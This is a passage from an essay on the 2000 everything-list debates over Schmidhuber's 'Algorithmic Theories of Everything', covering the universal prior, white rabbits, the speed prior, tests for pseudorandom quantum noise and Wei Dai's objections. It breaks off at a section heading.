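# Schmidhuber's "Algorithmic Theories of Everything" and the everything-list debates of 2000

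## The mailing list and the problem of weighting possible universes

The everything-list is an Internet mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++, founded it in January 1998. In 2000, members argued over whether an observer in a constantly branching world should expect to survive everything. A second argument began on 6 December, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber announced *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), a paper on how probable each computable universe is. Both arguments depend on how much each universe should count if every universe exists, a question Dai had put to the list when he founded it.

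The list grew out of a thread on the Extropians list, a forum for people with high hopes of future technology. A member had pointed Dai to an earlier paper of Schmidhuber's. Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, replied that the idea was probably not new, but that people had only recently noticed that it has consequences. He remembered Marvin Minsky mentioning it in a book without knowing what to make of it. He doubted that the Extropians list was the right place to pursue the consequences. A few hours later Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited subscribers to a new list and suggested five questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What is a reasonable probability distribution for the universe I am in, before and after I look at it? Why do we think the past and future are both non-random, but the future is more random than the past? Should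 we expect, before observing anything, a universe with infinitely many observers? How should we predict the future and "postdict" the past? He also listed some reading, which was Nick Bostrom on the Doomsday Argument, Schmidhuber's paper, and a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark.

Hal Finney, another programmer with a background in cryptography, came over from the Extropians thread. Russell Standish directed a high-performance computing unit at the University of New South Wales. Bruno Marchal, in Brussels, came to the subject from logic and the theory of computation. Jacques Mallah was one of the blunter critics. Marchal (1999) recalled in *Re: Turing vs math* that Mallah had once called one of Marchal's arguments a "crackpot proof". Schmidhuber, who worked at the IDSIA institute in Lugano, answered objections on the list, and his 2000 paper reuses some text from those answers. According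 to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai recommended Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity to everyone on the list in January 1999. Much of what follows requires a little of the material in that book.

### Why equal weights fail

If every possible universe exists, then some universes with exactly our past will continue tomorrow as they always have, and others will fall into disorder. The fact that both kinds exist gives an observer no reason to expect one future rather than the other.

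Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re: Turing vs math*, made the point with Bayes' rule. Write h for the past and hf for the complete history in which the future f follows it. Then:

P(hf | h) = P(h | hf) × P(hf) / P(h)

Here P(h | hf) equals 1, since a complete history contains its own past, and P(h) is the same for every future being compared. So the probability of a future is proportional to P(hf), the prior probability of the complete history. A prior is the probability assigned to each possible universe before taking any observation into account. The anthropic principle, that observers only find themselves in universes that permit observers, can't replace the prior, because many universes start like ours, with us in them, and then become irregular. List members usually spoke of "measure", the weight of a universe (or of an observer's experience) among all those that exist, which serves as a probability.

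Tegmark, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, held that every mathematical structure exists physically and that all of them have "equal statistical weight" to begin with. Schmidhuber objected that no such assignment exists. If each structure has the same positive weight ε, any collection of more than 1/ε of them has a total weight above 1. If each has weight zero, a countable infinity of them has a total weight of zero. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, had used the same fact against the hypothesis that one is equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers. Any workable distribution must favour some positions over others, and Dai accepted the favoured position as being like a physical constant, somewhat arbitrary but part of a complete theory.

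Tegmark had a possible answer to this problem. He thought it was not obvious that infinitely many structures contain observers and also look different to them, and equal weights work for a finite set. But his formula sums over structures, not appearances, and he allowed for large classes of structures that agree on everything we can measure so far. The predictions depend on whether such a class is counted once or very many times, so one needs a rule for unequal weights.

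### Program length as weight

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) assumed that a universe moves in discrete time steps and that a finite number of bits describes each state. Its history is then a string of symbols, and the universe is computable if some program prints that string. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer.

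Programs are also bitstrings, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits. So fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. With c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

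The universal prior, or Solomonoff-Levin prior, weights a string s by the probability that a machine fed random bits, one coin toss for each, will print it. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^-l, so each program that produces s adds 2^-l to the weight of s. A 10-bit program adds about one in a thousand, and a 30-bit program adds about one in a billion. The total can't exceed 1, because the machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. (The 1997 paper uses an alphabet of three symbols, and therefore powers of 1/3, but the difference isn't substantive.) A string has infinitely many programs, but Schmidhuber cites a theorem that the shortest ones account for its weight up to a constant factor. Simple universes are therefore more probable than complicated ones. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, had proposed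 the universal prior on the list as a measure on observers' momentary experiences, within five months of the list's founding.

The same paper argues for believing in all the universes. A computer can run every program by numbering them and giving the first every second computing step, the second every second one of the steps that remain, and so on, so that program k gets one step in 2^k. This procedure, called dovetailing, eventually reaches every step of every computable universe. A program that does this is very short, while a program for one arbitrarily chosen universe is, by the count above, usually about as long as that universe's whole history. Computing all the universes therefore takes less information than computing most single ones. Tegmark argued similarly that a trivial program prints all the whole numbers, while specifying a typical large number n takes about log₂ n bits.

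The word "arbitrarily" limits this argument. Our universe looks very regular, and a program for it alone might consist of some short laws plus a record of how every chance event turned out. A dovetailing program doesn't need that record, because it computes every possible outcome. If the noise is truly random, leaving out the record makes the program enormously shorter. If the noise is only pseudorandom, meaning it looks random but comes from a short program, then a program for our universe alone is also short, and the argument has much less force. Schmidhuber left this question open in 1997. By December 2000 he had sided with pseudorandomness, with a new "speed prior" that penalizes computing time as well as program length.

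### White rabbits

If all universes exist, then for each one that always follows its laws, there seem to be vastly more that follow them until noon today and then produce a dragon out of thin air. The problem is to explain why we never see such events. The philosopher John Leslie had called this the failure of induction. Members of the list called it the white rabbit problem, after Lewis Carroll's character, and their examples often involved flying rabbits.

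The universal prior allows a quick reply, because laws with an exception require a longer program than the laws alone. If the exception takes 100 bits to describe, the universe that contains it has roughly 2^-100 times the weight of the regular one.

That compares one regular universe with only one irregular one. There are a great many irregular ones, and their weights add up, but the sum is bounded. If a program of K bits fully determines a history, the history's weight never falls below 2^-K, however long it runs (under the version of the prior for programs that need not halt). That weight is also the product of the probabilities the prior gives to each successive bit. It follows that the probabilities of a departure from the law, summed over all time, can't exceed K ln 2, or about 0.7K. For laws of 1,000 bits, that makes fewer than 700 forecast departures over all time, and the chance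 of one at the next step falls towards zero as the lawful record grows. This is a good result, but it is weaker than the 2^-100 suggests, and it doesn't rule out a rabbit early on.

Finney saw a different problem, which the dovetailer itself creates. An unattributed message of 24 October 1999 in the thread *Re: Turing vs math*, which continues Finney's side of the exchange, explains it best. The dovetailer, the program that runs all programs, is among the shortest there are, so it has a very high weight. Its output contains flying rabbits. We are then quite likely to live in its output, and we lose the explanation of why we see no rabbits. Excluding the dovetailer because it computes many universes, and so doesn't count as a program for any one of them, seems to need an objective test of what makes "one universe". Maloney (1999), in the same thread, disliked any such exclusion, since the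 appeal of "everything exists" was that it needed no information at all.

Schmidhuber answered that the test already existed. The information in a universe is the length of the shortest program that computes that universe and nothing else. The digits of pi may contain every finite history, but a program that extracts the right stretch must specify where that stretch is, and those bits count toward its length. Dai's repair, as reported in the message of 24 October, is nearly the same. It adds the length of the program for the universe to the length of a second program that finds the structure of interest inside it. Picking a rabbit universe out of the dovetailer's output then takes at least as many bits as computing that universe directly. I think this fixes the problem. It also moves the weight from whole universes to things inside them, such as observers, which became a separate subject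 in the debates about survival.

Standish wanted the same result without a computer in the background. He sketched the idea in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* in July 1999, offered the list a full paper in *White Rabbits and QM* that November, and set the idea out in detail in *Why Occam's Razor* (2000). He starts from all infinite bitstrings and treats them equally. This works because the infinite strings are uncountable. Each string has weight zero, but a group of strings can have a positive weight. Nobody has to specify any bit, so the whole collection contains no information.

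An observer reads such a string from the front and attaches a meaning to it after some finite number of bits, n. The remaining bits are "don't care" bits. All strings that share the first n bits look the same to this observer, and together they make up 2^-n of the total. A world that takes 10 bits to recognise therefore has about a million times the measure of one that takes 30. The same is true under the universal prior, but here it is because the observer reads more strings as the simpler world. In general, the measure of a meaning s is the sum of 2^-|p| over all the beginnings p that the observer reads as s. A dragon that forms out of air has a tiny measure because the string would have to specify the states of some 10^30 molecules.

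Almost all infinite strings are noise from end to end, and an observer who reacted to every bit would see chaos. The second part of the answer is Standish's reply that evolution has made us robust classifiers, who recognise a lion despite some stray detail. He notes that neural networks have this robustness, unlike Turing machines in general.

This fits poorly with the mathematics he borrows. His formula coincides with the universal prior only when the observer is a universal Turing machine, but he also requires the observer to finish reading every string in finite time, which no universal machine does. For real observers, the weights still fall as the number of bits read increases, but the theorems about universal machines no longer apply, and there is no limit to how much two observers may disagree about measure. Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, granted that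 a measure relative to the observer could remove the white rabbits, but objected that it doesn't explain why one is this kind of observer and not another. Marcus Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) later proved a version of Occam's razor using a related approach. It counts all programs up to a length L, lets L grow without limit, and assumes that our place among the computable universes is random. The proof still relies on a fixed universal machine, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing one.

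### A machine rigged for one film

On 31 January 2000, Thisell (2000) asked the list in *Absolute measure* what the measure of a transcript of *The Phantom Menace* is. He imagined a machine that prints the transcript if the first bit of its program is 1, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as an ordinary universal machine would. Half of all random programs start with 1, and a few of the others also print the transcript, so its measure on this machine is above 1/2. Finney had made the same complaint in October 1999, using a machine built to favour a flying-rabbit universe.

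The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Schmidhuber calls the compiler theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a fixed string of c bits, a compiler, that makes V behave like U. Put it in front of any program for U, and V produces the same output. No string's complexity on V therefore exceeds its complexity on U by more than c bits, and its weight on V is at least 2^-c times its weight on U. The number c depends on the two machines and not on the string. (All this concerns program length. Running time depends on the machine in other ways, which Dai raised against the speed prior.)

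On Thisell's machine the compiler is a single 0, so every string other than the transcript has exactly half its usual weight, and the ratios among those strings don't change. This bears out what Schmidhuber had told Finney. One could build a machine with millions of states to favour flying rabbits, he said, where the smallest universal machines need ten or so, but almost all universes would keep nearly the same shortest programs.

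In the other direction the constant is far larger. An ordinary machine that imitates Thisell's needs a compiler that contains the transcript. If the transcript compresses to 200,000 bits, c is about 200,000, and the theorem allows the probabilities the two machines assign to the transcript to differ by a factor of about 2^200,000. Such a constant hardly matters for strings of many billions of bits with no short description. But the laws of physics may have a short description, and the choice of machine can greatly change the relative probabilities of short programs. If one possible future has a 10-bit program and another has a 30-bit program, the odds favor the first by about a million to one. A machine that shortens the second program by 20 bits makes the odds even. Maloney suspected this problem in 1999, when he wrote that even a constant factor would upset the calculation of what one will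 see next.

Counting states to show that the rigged machine is less natural than the ten-state machine already assumes the preference for simplicity that the prior was supposed to explain. Thisell suggested weighting each machine by how easily other machines emulate it. Measure would flow around the network until it settled, leaving contrived machines with little. He doubted that the equations had a unique solution. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2006), analysed a scheme of this kind, in which universal computers emulate one another at random, and proved that no stationary distribution exists over the set of all computers, so the measure never settles. Restricting the scheme to a subclass of computers can remove part of the dependence on the machine, but somebody has to choose the subclass. The usual practice, which Müller's later *Law without law* (2017) also follows, is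 to fix any one universal machine and accept the constant.

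## Describable universes and the speed prior in Schmidhuber's paper

Schmidhuber also fixes one universal machine and accepts the constant that comes with that choice. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he lets the machine correct what it has already printed, which admits universes that an ordinary program can't produce. Most of the theorems come from this change. He then gives less weight to universes that take longer to compute, which leaves the universes he has just admitted with almost none. The predictions about physics come from this weighting.

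Schmidhuber assumes that our universe's history is describable, meaning that some finite program produces it and revises each bit only finitely often. He also assumes that the probabilities of the possible histories are describable. Because there are only countably many finite programs but uncountably many infinite bitstrings, the first assumption excludes nearly every conceivable infinite history. For example, it excludes a universe whose noise is an endless series of fair coin tosses, because such a series almost certainly has no finite program. The assumption still allows quantum mechanics as we observe it. In Schmidhuber's model, each state of the universe follows from the previous state plus noise from a pseudorandom subroutine, and this noise determines how each quantum measurement turns out.

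Schmidhuber writes that there is no physical evidence against the premise, and he admits that it is a "major inductive bias". If the universe is infinite, the premise already contains much of his most striking conclusion, that nothing is truly random. It excludes no finite universe, since every finite history has a program that lists it, so any conclusions about a finite universe have to come from the weights.

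### Machines that correct their output

A monotone machine prints its output from left to right and cannot change a bit it has printed. An enumerable output machine may change earlier bits as long as the output only moves forward in alphabetical order, so 0110 may become 0111 or 1000 but not 0101. A general Turing machine may change or delete any earlier output, and it describes a string if every bit eventually stops changing.

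Schmidhuber shows the difference with a universe driven by the halting problem. Its nth noise bit is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs eventually halts, and 0 if that program runs forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can work out all of these bits. A monotone machine that prints 0 for a program still running may turn out to be wrong, and if it waits for the program to halt, it may wait forever. A general machine can print 0 for every program, run them all by dovetailing, and change a 0 to a 1 whenever a program halts, recomputing the later history each time. Only finitely many noise bits come before any given moment, so the history up to that moment eventually stops changing. The universe is therefore describable, although no machine can print it without corrections. (An enumerable output machine could list the noise bits alone, since they only ever go from 0 to 1. The history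 built on them might have to move backwards in the alphabet.)

Whether a string can be compressed also depends on the machine. Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a universal machine will halt when coin tosses supply its program. Printing the first n bits of Ω takes a program of about n bits on a monotone machine, but only about log n bits on an enumerable output machine. The enumerable output machine runs all programs and adds 2^-l to a running total whenever a program of length l halts, so the total only rises. Schmidhuber also constructs strings that have no short program even on an enumerable output machine but do have one on a general machine.

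No procedure can decide in every case whether a general machine's output will settle, not even one that may change its answer finitely many times. Marcus Hutter contributed a proof that no single distribution dominates all those that a general machine can approximate. The central theorem therefore uses enumerable output machines, for which a dominant distribution exists.

### Short descriptions and probability

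Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program for x on a universal enumerable output machine, and let P(x) be the probability that the machine produces x from coin tosses. Schmidhuber proves, as Theorem 5.3, that for some constant c:

2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ c × K(x)² × 2^-K(x)

If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the factor K(x)² is a million, or about 2^20. The probability then lies between 2^-1000 and about c × 2^-980, so a universe without a short description is very improbable.

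The lower bound holds because the shortest program is one of the programs that produce x. For the upper bound, Schmidhuber gives each string an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the string's probability, and arranges the intervals in alphabetical order of their strings. An interval of length 2^-m contains a number that takes about m bits to write down. Those bits, together with a record of how many there are, serve as a program for the string, so a probable string must have a short program. The factor K(x)² accounts for the extra bits needed to record that number. As the machine improves its estimates, the boundaries between intervals move only to the left, so its output moves only forward in alphabetical order, as the rules for this machine require.

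The theorem compares single histories. Schmidhuber concedes that the most complex universes together keep a nonvanishing probability, so he has only partly justified Occam's razor. For example, a short program of q bits can copy random input bits to its output forever. It contributes a total probability of 2^-q, spread over uncountably many patternless histories that each have probability zero.

A lawful version of this program is a bigger problem for his view of noise. A program that encodes the laws of physics and takes its noise from the random input is shorter than one that encodes the same laws and includes a pseudorandom generator. If the generator takes 200 bits, the truly noisy histories together have about 2^200 times the weight of the pseudorandom one. Program length alone therefore gives us no reason to expect, before looking, that quantum noise has a hidden pattern. If the noisy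 histories are infinite, the premise can rule them out, but the weights give no reason to do so.

### FAST

The crudest way to compute everything is to print every string in order of length. This method has to print about 40 million symbols to reach a string of twenty 1s, the last of the 20-bit strings. The simple dovetailing in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper is much faster. If the program that prints 1s forever is fifth in line, it gets one step in 32, so at one symbol per step it needs 20 × 32 = 640 steps to print twenty 1s.

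But simple dovetailing gives very little time to programs late in the list. In a list ordered by length, a 10-bit program is about thousandth, so it gets one step in roughly 2^1000. Schmidhuber's procedure FAST, adapted from Leonid Levin's search method, allocates time by length instead. In phase i, each program p of length l(p) up to i runs for 2^(i−l(p)) instructions. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 instructions, a 9-bit program gets two and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, these numbers double, and 11-bit programs get their first instruction. Because no program is the beginning of another, the runs in phase i add up to at most 2^i instructions.

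A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes in phase l + log₂ t, rounded up. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore delays the finish by one phase, as does doubling its running time. A 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps finishes in phase 20, and so does a 19-bit program that takes two steps. The smallest value of l + log₂ t among the programs for x is the Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x).

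FAST therefore needs at most about 2^(l+2) × t steps to finish what the program alone does in t steps. The slowdown depends on the program's length l, not on how long the universe runs. In *on formally describable universes and measures*, the message that announced the paper to the list, Schmidhuber (2000) called it "somewhat surprising" that computing all the other universes hardly slows down any one of them. This is true only if constant factors are ignored, and for a universe whose program has 1,000 bits, the factor is around 10^301.

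### From FAST to the speed prior

Schmidhuber turns this cost into a probability with Postulate 6.1. It requires that the total prior probability of everything the most efficient method can't compute within time t be inversely proportional to t. Each phase of FAST costs about twice as much as the one before, so each should have half the weight. This gives the speed prior:

S(x) = Σ 2^-i × S_i(x), summed over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

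Here S_i(x) is the sum of 2^-l(p) over the programs p whose output begins with x in phase i. A 10-bit program that takes 2^10 steps to print x first counts in phase 20, so it adds 2^-10 × (2^-20 + 2^-21 + …), or 2^-29, to S(x). If it took 2^20 steps, it would add 2^-39, so a program about a thousand times slower has about a thousandth of the weight. Length reduces the weight twice, because a longer program is less likely to be spelled out by random bits and first runs in a later phase.

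Running the first i phases gives S(x) to within 2^-i, because the later phases have a total weight of only 2^-i. For the universal prior, however, no computable rule gives the number of phases needed to reach a chosen accuracy. Schmidhuber compares using the universal prior to picking a phase infinitely late, which no computer with limited resources could reach. He assumes that whoever or whatever computes our universe also has limited resources, an assumption Dai soon questioned.

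The algorithm GUESS draws strings from S by tossing a coin. It tosses until heads comes up and, if that takes i tosses, sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then starts the machine. Each time the machine needs an input bit, GUESS tosses the coin to supply it and halves the limit. It stops when the number of steps exceeds the limit. Heads first comes up on the tenth toss about once in a thousand trials. The limit is then 1,024 steps, and a program that reads six bits has 16 steps to run in. The average initial limit is infinite because a limit of 2^i has probability 2^-i, so every i adds 1 to the average.

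Under GUESS, truly random histories lose weight quickly. Suppose a universe takes n noise bits from the coin. Each particular outcome has probability 2^-n, and reading the bits also cuts the allowed running time by a factor of 2^n, so the weight of each noisy history falls as 4^-n. There are 2^n such histories, so their combined weight falls as 2^-n. A 200-bit pseudorandom generator multiplies a history's weight by 4^-200, or 2^-400, but only once. If the running times are otherwise similar, the pseudorandom history outweighs all the truly noisy ones together after about 400 noise bits. In *Computing Randomness*, Schmidhuber (2001) made this point to the list in terms of time, writing that each new bit of a truly random history takes at least twice as long to compute as the entire history before it.

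Schmidhuber also proves that fast explanations eventually outweigh slow ones. Suppose that a program of l bits prints the first n bits of a history within f(n) steps. If g grows faster than f, the share of the weight held by programs that need at least g(n) steps tends to zero. His proof bounds their weight relative to the fast programs by 2^l × f(n)/g(n). With l = 1,000, f(n) = n and g(n) = n², this bound falls below 1 only after 2^1000 bits of history, so it is useless for any record we could collect. The theorem also applies only if the history has a fast program, which is disputed for quantum noise.

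### What Schmidhuber predicts

If our universe comes from the speed prior, the noise in it must come from a short and fast program. Schmidhuber applies this to beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Physicists treat the moment of decay as random. He expects a simple generator to fix it, possibly with a pattern that connects neutrons far apart. The generator can't be too trivial, he adds, or the universe might be too simple for observers like us to evolve in it. He expects the same of measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated at a distance. On his view, the branches of Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory are different programs whose outputs agree up to some moment, and we are more likely to find ourselves in a branch with a short and fast program. (This matters for the question of survival across branches.)

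His other prediction is about when the universe will end. If the history has reached the current phase of FAST, the chance that it continues into the next is at most 1/2. If the computing time is proportional to the universe's age, the universe will last 2^n times its present age with probability at most 2^-n. It therefore has at most about a one in a thousand chance of getting a thousand times older. The chance is lower still if later states take longer to compute than earlier ones. The bound fails if the early states were much harder to compute and we are still in that early period. Schmidhuber admits that nobody can verify this prediction, and surviving one doubling would be only weak evidence against it.

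The prediction about noise is easier to confirm than to refute. Anyone who found the generator could confirm it by forecasting the next decay, but failing to find the generator would be only weak evidence against it. Schmidhuber notes that the second billion bits of π look random although a short program computes them. Gaps in the data make a rule even harder to find. It is easy to see the rule in 1, 2, 3, … 100, but not in 7, 19, 54, 57 alone. Levin's search would eventually find a program that fits, but there is no known limit on how long that would take. The universe might even be built so that its inhabitants can't get at the generator.

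Yurtsever (1999) calculated in *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness* that if a hidden generator starts from a one-megabyte seed, one would need 2^(2^23) + 1 series of measurements to be sure of seeing a repetition. The speed prior heavily penalises such a long seed, so anyone who accepts it should expect a shorter one. But even a 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try.

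### Bell's theorem and the hidden generator

Bell's theorem limits where such a generator could get its information. In the standard test, two distant experimenters each receive one particle of an entangled pair and choose between two measurements, each with the result +1 or −1. Suppose that the particles carry their answers with them, a and a′ on one side and b and b′ on the other. Then:

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

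One of the two brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the whole expression is 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows an average of about 2.83. Nonaka, Agüero and colleagues recorded values up to 2.73 with entangled photons in optical fibre (*Testing randomness of series generated in Bell's experiment*, 2022).

So a generator cannot compute each result only from conditions near that particle. The result on one side must depend on the choice made on the other, unless the experimenters' choices are correlated with the particles. Schmidhuber foresaw this and wrote that the regularity might be nonlocal. A program that computes a whole universe can easily look up a distant setting. But this dependence on distant settings is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that our universe may be fast because simple processors compute it, each in contact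 with only a few neighbours. He made that suggestion on the condition that the noise needs no more long-distance communication than the classical laws do.

Yurtsever argued that compressible quantum results would allow signals faster than light. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, measure entangled pairs along the same axis and get identical strings of bits. To send a 0, Bob keeps using that axis, and Alice's string is sometimes compressible. To send a 1, he picks his axes at random, which makes her string incompressible. Alice reads the message by checking whether her string can be compressed, but no algorithm can check this reliably, so Yurtsever gives her an approximate value of Ω. He also lets Bob get his random axes from something like a roulette wheel. In Schmidhuber's universe the wheel is pseudorandom too, so Yurtsever's argument assumes a source of true randomness that Schmidhuber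 denies exists.

Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, found a version without that flaw. They suppose that an unknown program computes Bob's result from Alice's setting, his own setting and the number of the round. In some rounds, Alice and Bob use settings agreed in advance, and Bob searches a list of all fast enough programs for the first one that fits the results so far. In the other rounds, Alice's setting carries her message. Bob chooses a setting for which his current program gives different results depending on hers, then infers her setting from his result. An algorithm can decide which rounds are of each kind, provided that its output is too hard for the hidden program to predict. After finitely many mistakes, Bob has a program that works.

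Alice and Bob need to know only an upper limit on the hidden program's running time. The speed prior makes very slow programs improbable, so this result is a bigger problem for Schmidhuber's generator than for an arbitrary computable one. If the generator is fast and nonlocal, faster-than-light signalling is possible in principle. Schmidhuber could reply that the generator also depends on the state of the rest of the universe, or that Alice and Bob can't choose their settings independently of it. In practice, Bob might have to try an astronomical number of programs, and he would never know when he had found the right one.

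### Searches for a pattern

Physicists had already searched for patterns in beta decay when Schmidhuber suggested that none had been found because nobody had systematically looked. In *Search for non-Poissonian behavior in nuclear β decay*, Concas and Lissia (1996) counted decays of samarium-151 over intervals from a thousandth of a second to about 14 hours. The counts followed the Poisson distribution, which is what independent random events produce. *Independent check of sporadic beta decay anomalies reported earlier by Parkhomov* (2025) describes a test of radioactive potassium and strontium at the focus of a steel mirror pointed at the sky, an arrangement in which Parkhomov had reported bursts of activity. Recordings of 27 and 24 days showed ordinary Poisson counts. Both results count against crude irregularities in the decay rate, but they barely test Schmidhuber's prediction, because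 a good pseudorandom generator would produce Poisson counts too.

Tests on quantum random number generators come closer. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu, 2009) compared strings of 2^32 quantum bits with the bits of π and the output of ordinary software, and found some statistically significant differences. A few months later, *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) presented finite tests as evidence that no algorithm can reproduce quantum randomness. This would contradict Schmidhuber, but finite tests can't establish it, because for any finite string there is a program that prints it, and a difference from a few familiar generators doesn't rule out an unfamiliar one.

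Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, tried a less direct test. They used quantum-generated bits to pick numbers for a procedure that proves other numbers composite. In theory, the procedure is sure to succeed with incompressible strings but may fail with compressible ones. The quantum-generated bits showed no strong advantage over pseudorandom ones. One test found significant differences, but it was unclear whether compressibility had caused them. Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, judged those results inconclusive.

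Schmidhuber also proposed re-examining data from experiments on entangled particles, and researchers have found patterns in such data. Nonaka and colleagues report that 91% of their series of paired photon results failed standard tests of randomness. They attribute the failures to unequal detectors and imperfect alignment. The series they built from the time between paired detections all passed. They also describe a run of a Bell experiment in Innsbruck in which analysts could predict up to 20 bits in advance. The experimenters had already dismantled the apparatus, so nobody could confirm the cause, but it was probably drift between the clocks at the two stations. A simpler experiment with a single clock showed no such pattern. A hidden generator would have to leave the same pattern in different apparatus, and none of these experiments has found such a pattern.

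## Wei Dai's objections to the speed prior and Schmidhuber's replies

On 17 December 2000, eleven days after the announcement, Dai wrote that he had just read the paper and had noticed something strange about the speed prior, S. A random string of n bits has a probability of about 2^-n under every other prior the list had seen, but about 2^-2n under S. Dai thought it might make sense to favour strings that are fast to compute, but not to make random strings so much less likely than necessary. He suspected that this was why S predicts a pseudorandom universe when the other priors don't. Schmidhuber replied the next day, quoting the message.

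### What a random bit costs

Dai's figure follows because program length enters S twice. A random n-bit string has no program much shorter than itself, so coin tosses produce its program with probability about 2^-n. That program first runs in phase n, and the weights of phase n and all later phases add up to 2^-(n−1), which is another factor of about 2^-n. The product is about 2^-2n, ignoring constants and the few extra phases the program needs to finish.

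A random string of 20 bits has a probability of about 10^-12 under S and about 10^-6 under the universal prior. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, and nearly all of them are random. Up to smaller factors, their total weight is about 1 under the universal prior and one in a million under S. Filan, Hutter and Leike later proved in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that in general, up to a constant factor, S(x) is the sum of 2^-2l(p)/t over all programs p that produce x, where l(p) is the program's length and t is its running time.

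The second factor of 2^-n arises because all the universes share one computer. GUESS halves the remaining time at each random bit so that the continuations with 0 and 1 get equal time. Schmidhuber's postulate gives the same result without the formula. FAST takes about 2^n steps to reach the random n-bit strings, so the postulate allows them a total probability of only about 2^-n, divided among about 2^n strings.

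Schmidhuber replied on 18 December that Dai's point was "not quite true". In his view, all the priors in the paper predict a pseudorandom generator, and S adds only the prediction that the generator is fast. Citing Theorems 5.3 to 5.6, he said that even the priors based on machines that correct their output give a vanishing probability to any truly random universe. They differ from S in giving some weight to generators so slow that nobody could ever detect them. He added that infinite random strings make no sense from a computational point of view.

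Dai replied the same day that this didn't address his question. Each truly random universe is very improbable, but there are so many of them that the two factors cancel out. The theorems Schmidhuber cited limit the probability of a single history, but Dai was asking about the combined probability of all the random ones.

Schmidhuber's own concession about the most complex universes supports Dai here. He writes that under the prior for enumerable output machines, an observer has a nonvanishing chance of ending up in one of them, but that under the speed prior S, the "sheer number" of slowly computable strings can't make up for the speed of the others. So he knew that large numbers of improbable universes can matter under one prior and not under another, which is the difference Dai had asked him to justify. His remark about infinite random strings doesn't help, because Dai's calculation works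 for any finite n, and every finite string has a program.

### Programs X and Y

Dai compared two programs, X and Y, that both contain the laws of our universe. X reads any random bits it needs from the rest of its input. Y treats the rest of its input as the program of a pseudorandom generator and takes its "random" bits from that generator. X should be a little shorter, since it only has to copy its input.

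Suppose that X has 1,000 bits and Y has 1,010, that the shortest suitable generator has 90 bits, and that all the programs run at about the same speed. There are 2^n programs that combine X with n noise bits, each 1,000 + n bits long. Their total weight under the universal prior is 2^n × 2^-(1000+n), or 2^-1000, whatever n is. Under S it is 2^n × 2^-2(1000+n), or 2^-(2000+n), which halves with each additional noise bit. Y with its generator is a single program of 1,100 bits, and its weight doesn't depend on n.

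| Noise bits so far | X, universal prior | Y with generator, universal prior | X, speed prior | Y with generator, speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^-1000 | 2^-1100 | 2^-2000 | 2^-2200 |
| 200 | 2^-1000 | 2^-1100 | 2^-2200 | 2^-2200 |
| 1,000 | 2^-1000 | 2^-1100 | 2^-3000 | 2^-2200 |

Under the universal prior, Y always remains less probable. All the programs that begin with Y have a total weight of at most 2^-1010, even counting every possible generator. Under S, Y becomes equally probable after 200 noise bits and 2^800 times as probable after 1,000.

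Running time makes little difference unless it is extreme. A generator that slowed the whole computation down a million times would delay the point where Y overtakes X by only 20 bits. But if the running time doubled with each noise bit, Y would never overtake X. Schmidhuber was therefore right that S predicts a fast generator, but S predicts a generator at all only because each random bit divides the probability by 4. Dai insisted that the right factor is 2.

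Schmidhuber gives another reason in the paper for preferring Y. Drawing a universe at random seems to need a source of true randomness, which he finds unsatisfactory as an explanation because random strings have no compact explanation. He avoids needing one by running all possible input programs and adding up the weights of those that produce a given string. But this method works just as well for X. A dovetailer can run X with every possible input, and the inhabitants of nearly all the resulting universes see patternless noise, although the computation is deterministic.

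Dai concluded from the factor of 4 that if all apparent randomness comes from a generator, one could in theory compute the entire history of the universe from the information in a single tea leaf. In the example, fewer than 2^1101 programs are as short as Y with its generator. A few thousand bits of quantum noise from the leaf would rule out nearly all the wrong ones, even allowing for the bits needed to locate the leaf in that history. Running the remaining program would then produce the rest of the history. Under X, one could not infer anything about the noise elsewhere from the noise in the leaf.

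Dai thought this counterintuitive, but it isn't a contradiction, and Schmidhuber was willing to accept something close to it. He writes in the paper that if a short program computes the world, the world's algorithmic entropy (roughly, the length of its shortest description) doesn't increase over time. Nobody could carry out the search anyway, with up to 2^1101 programs to try. I give more weight to the table than to the tea leaf, because the table shows that the prediction comes from how S counts random bits and not from anything we have observed about noise.

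### A computer that copies itself

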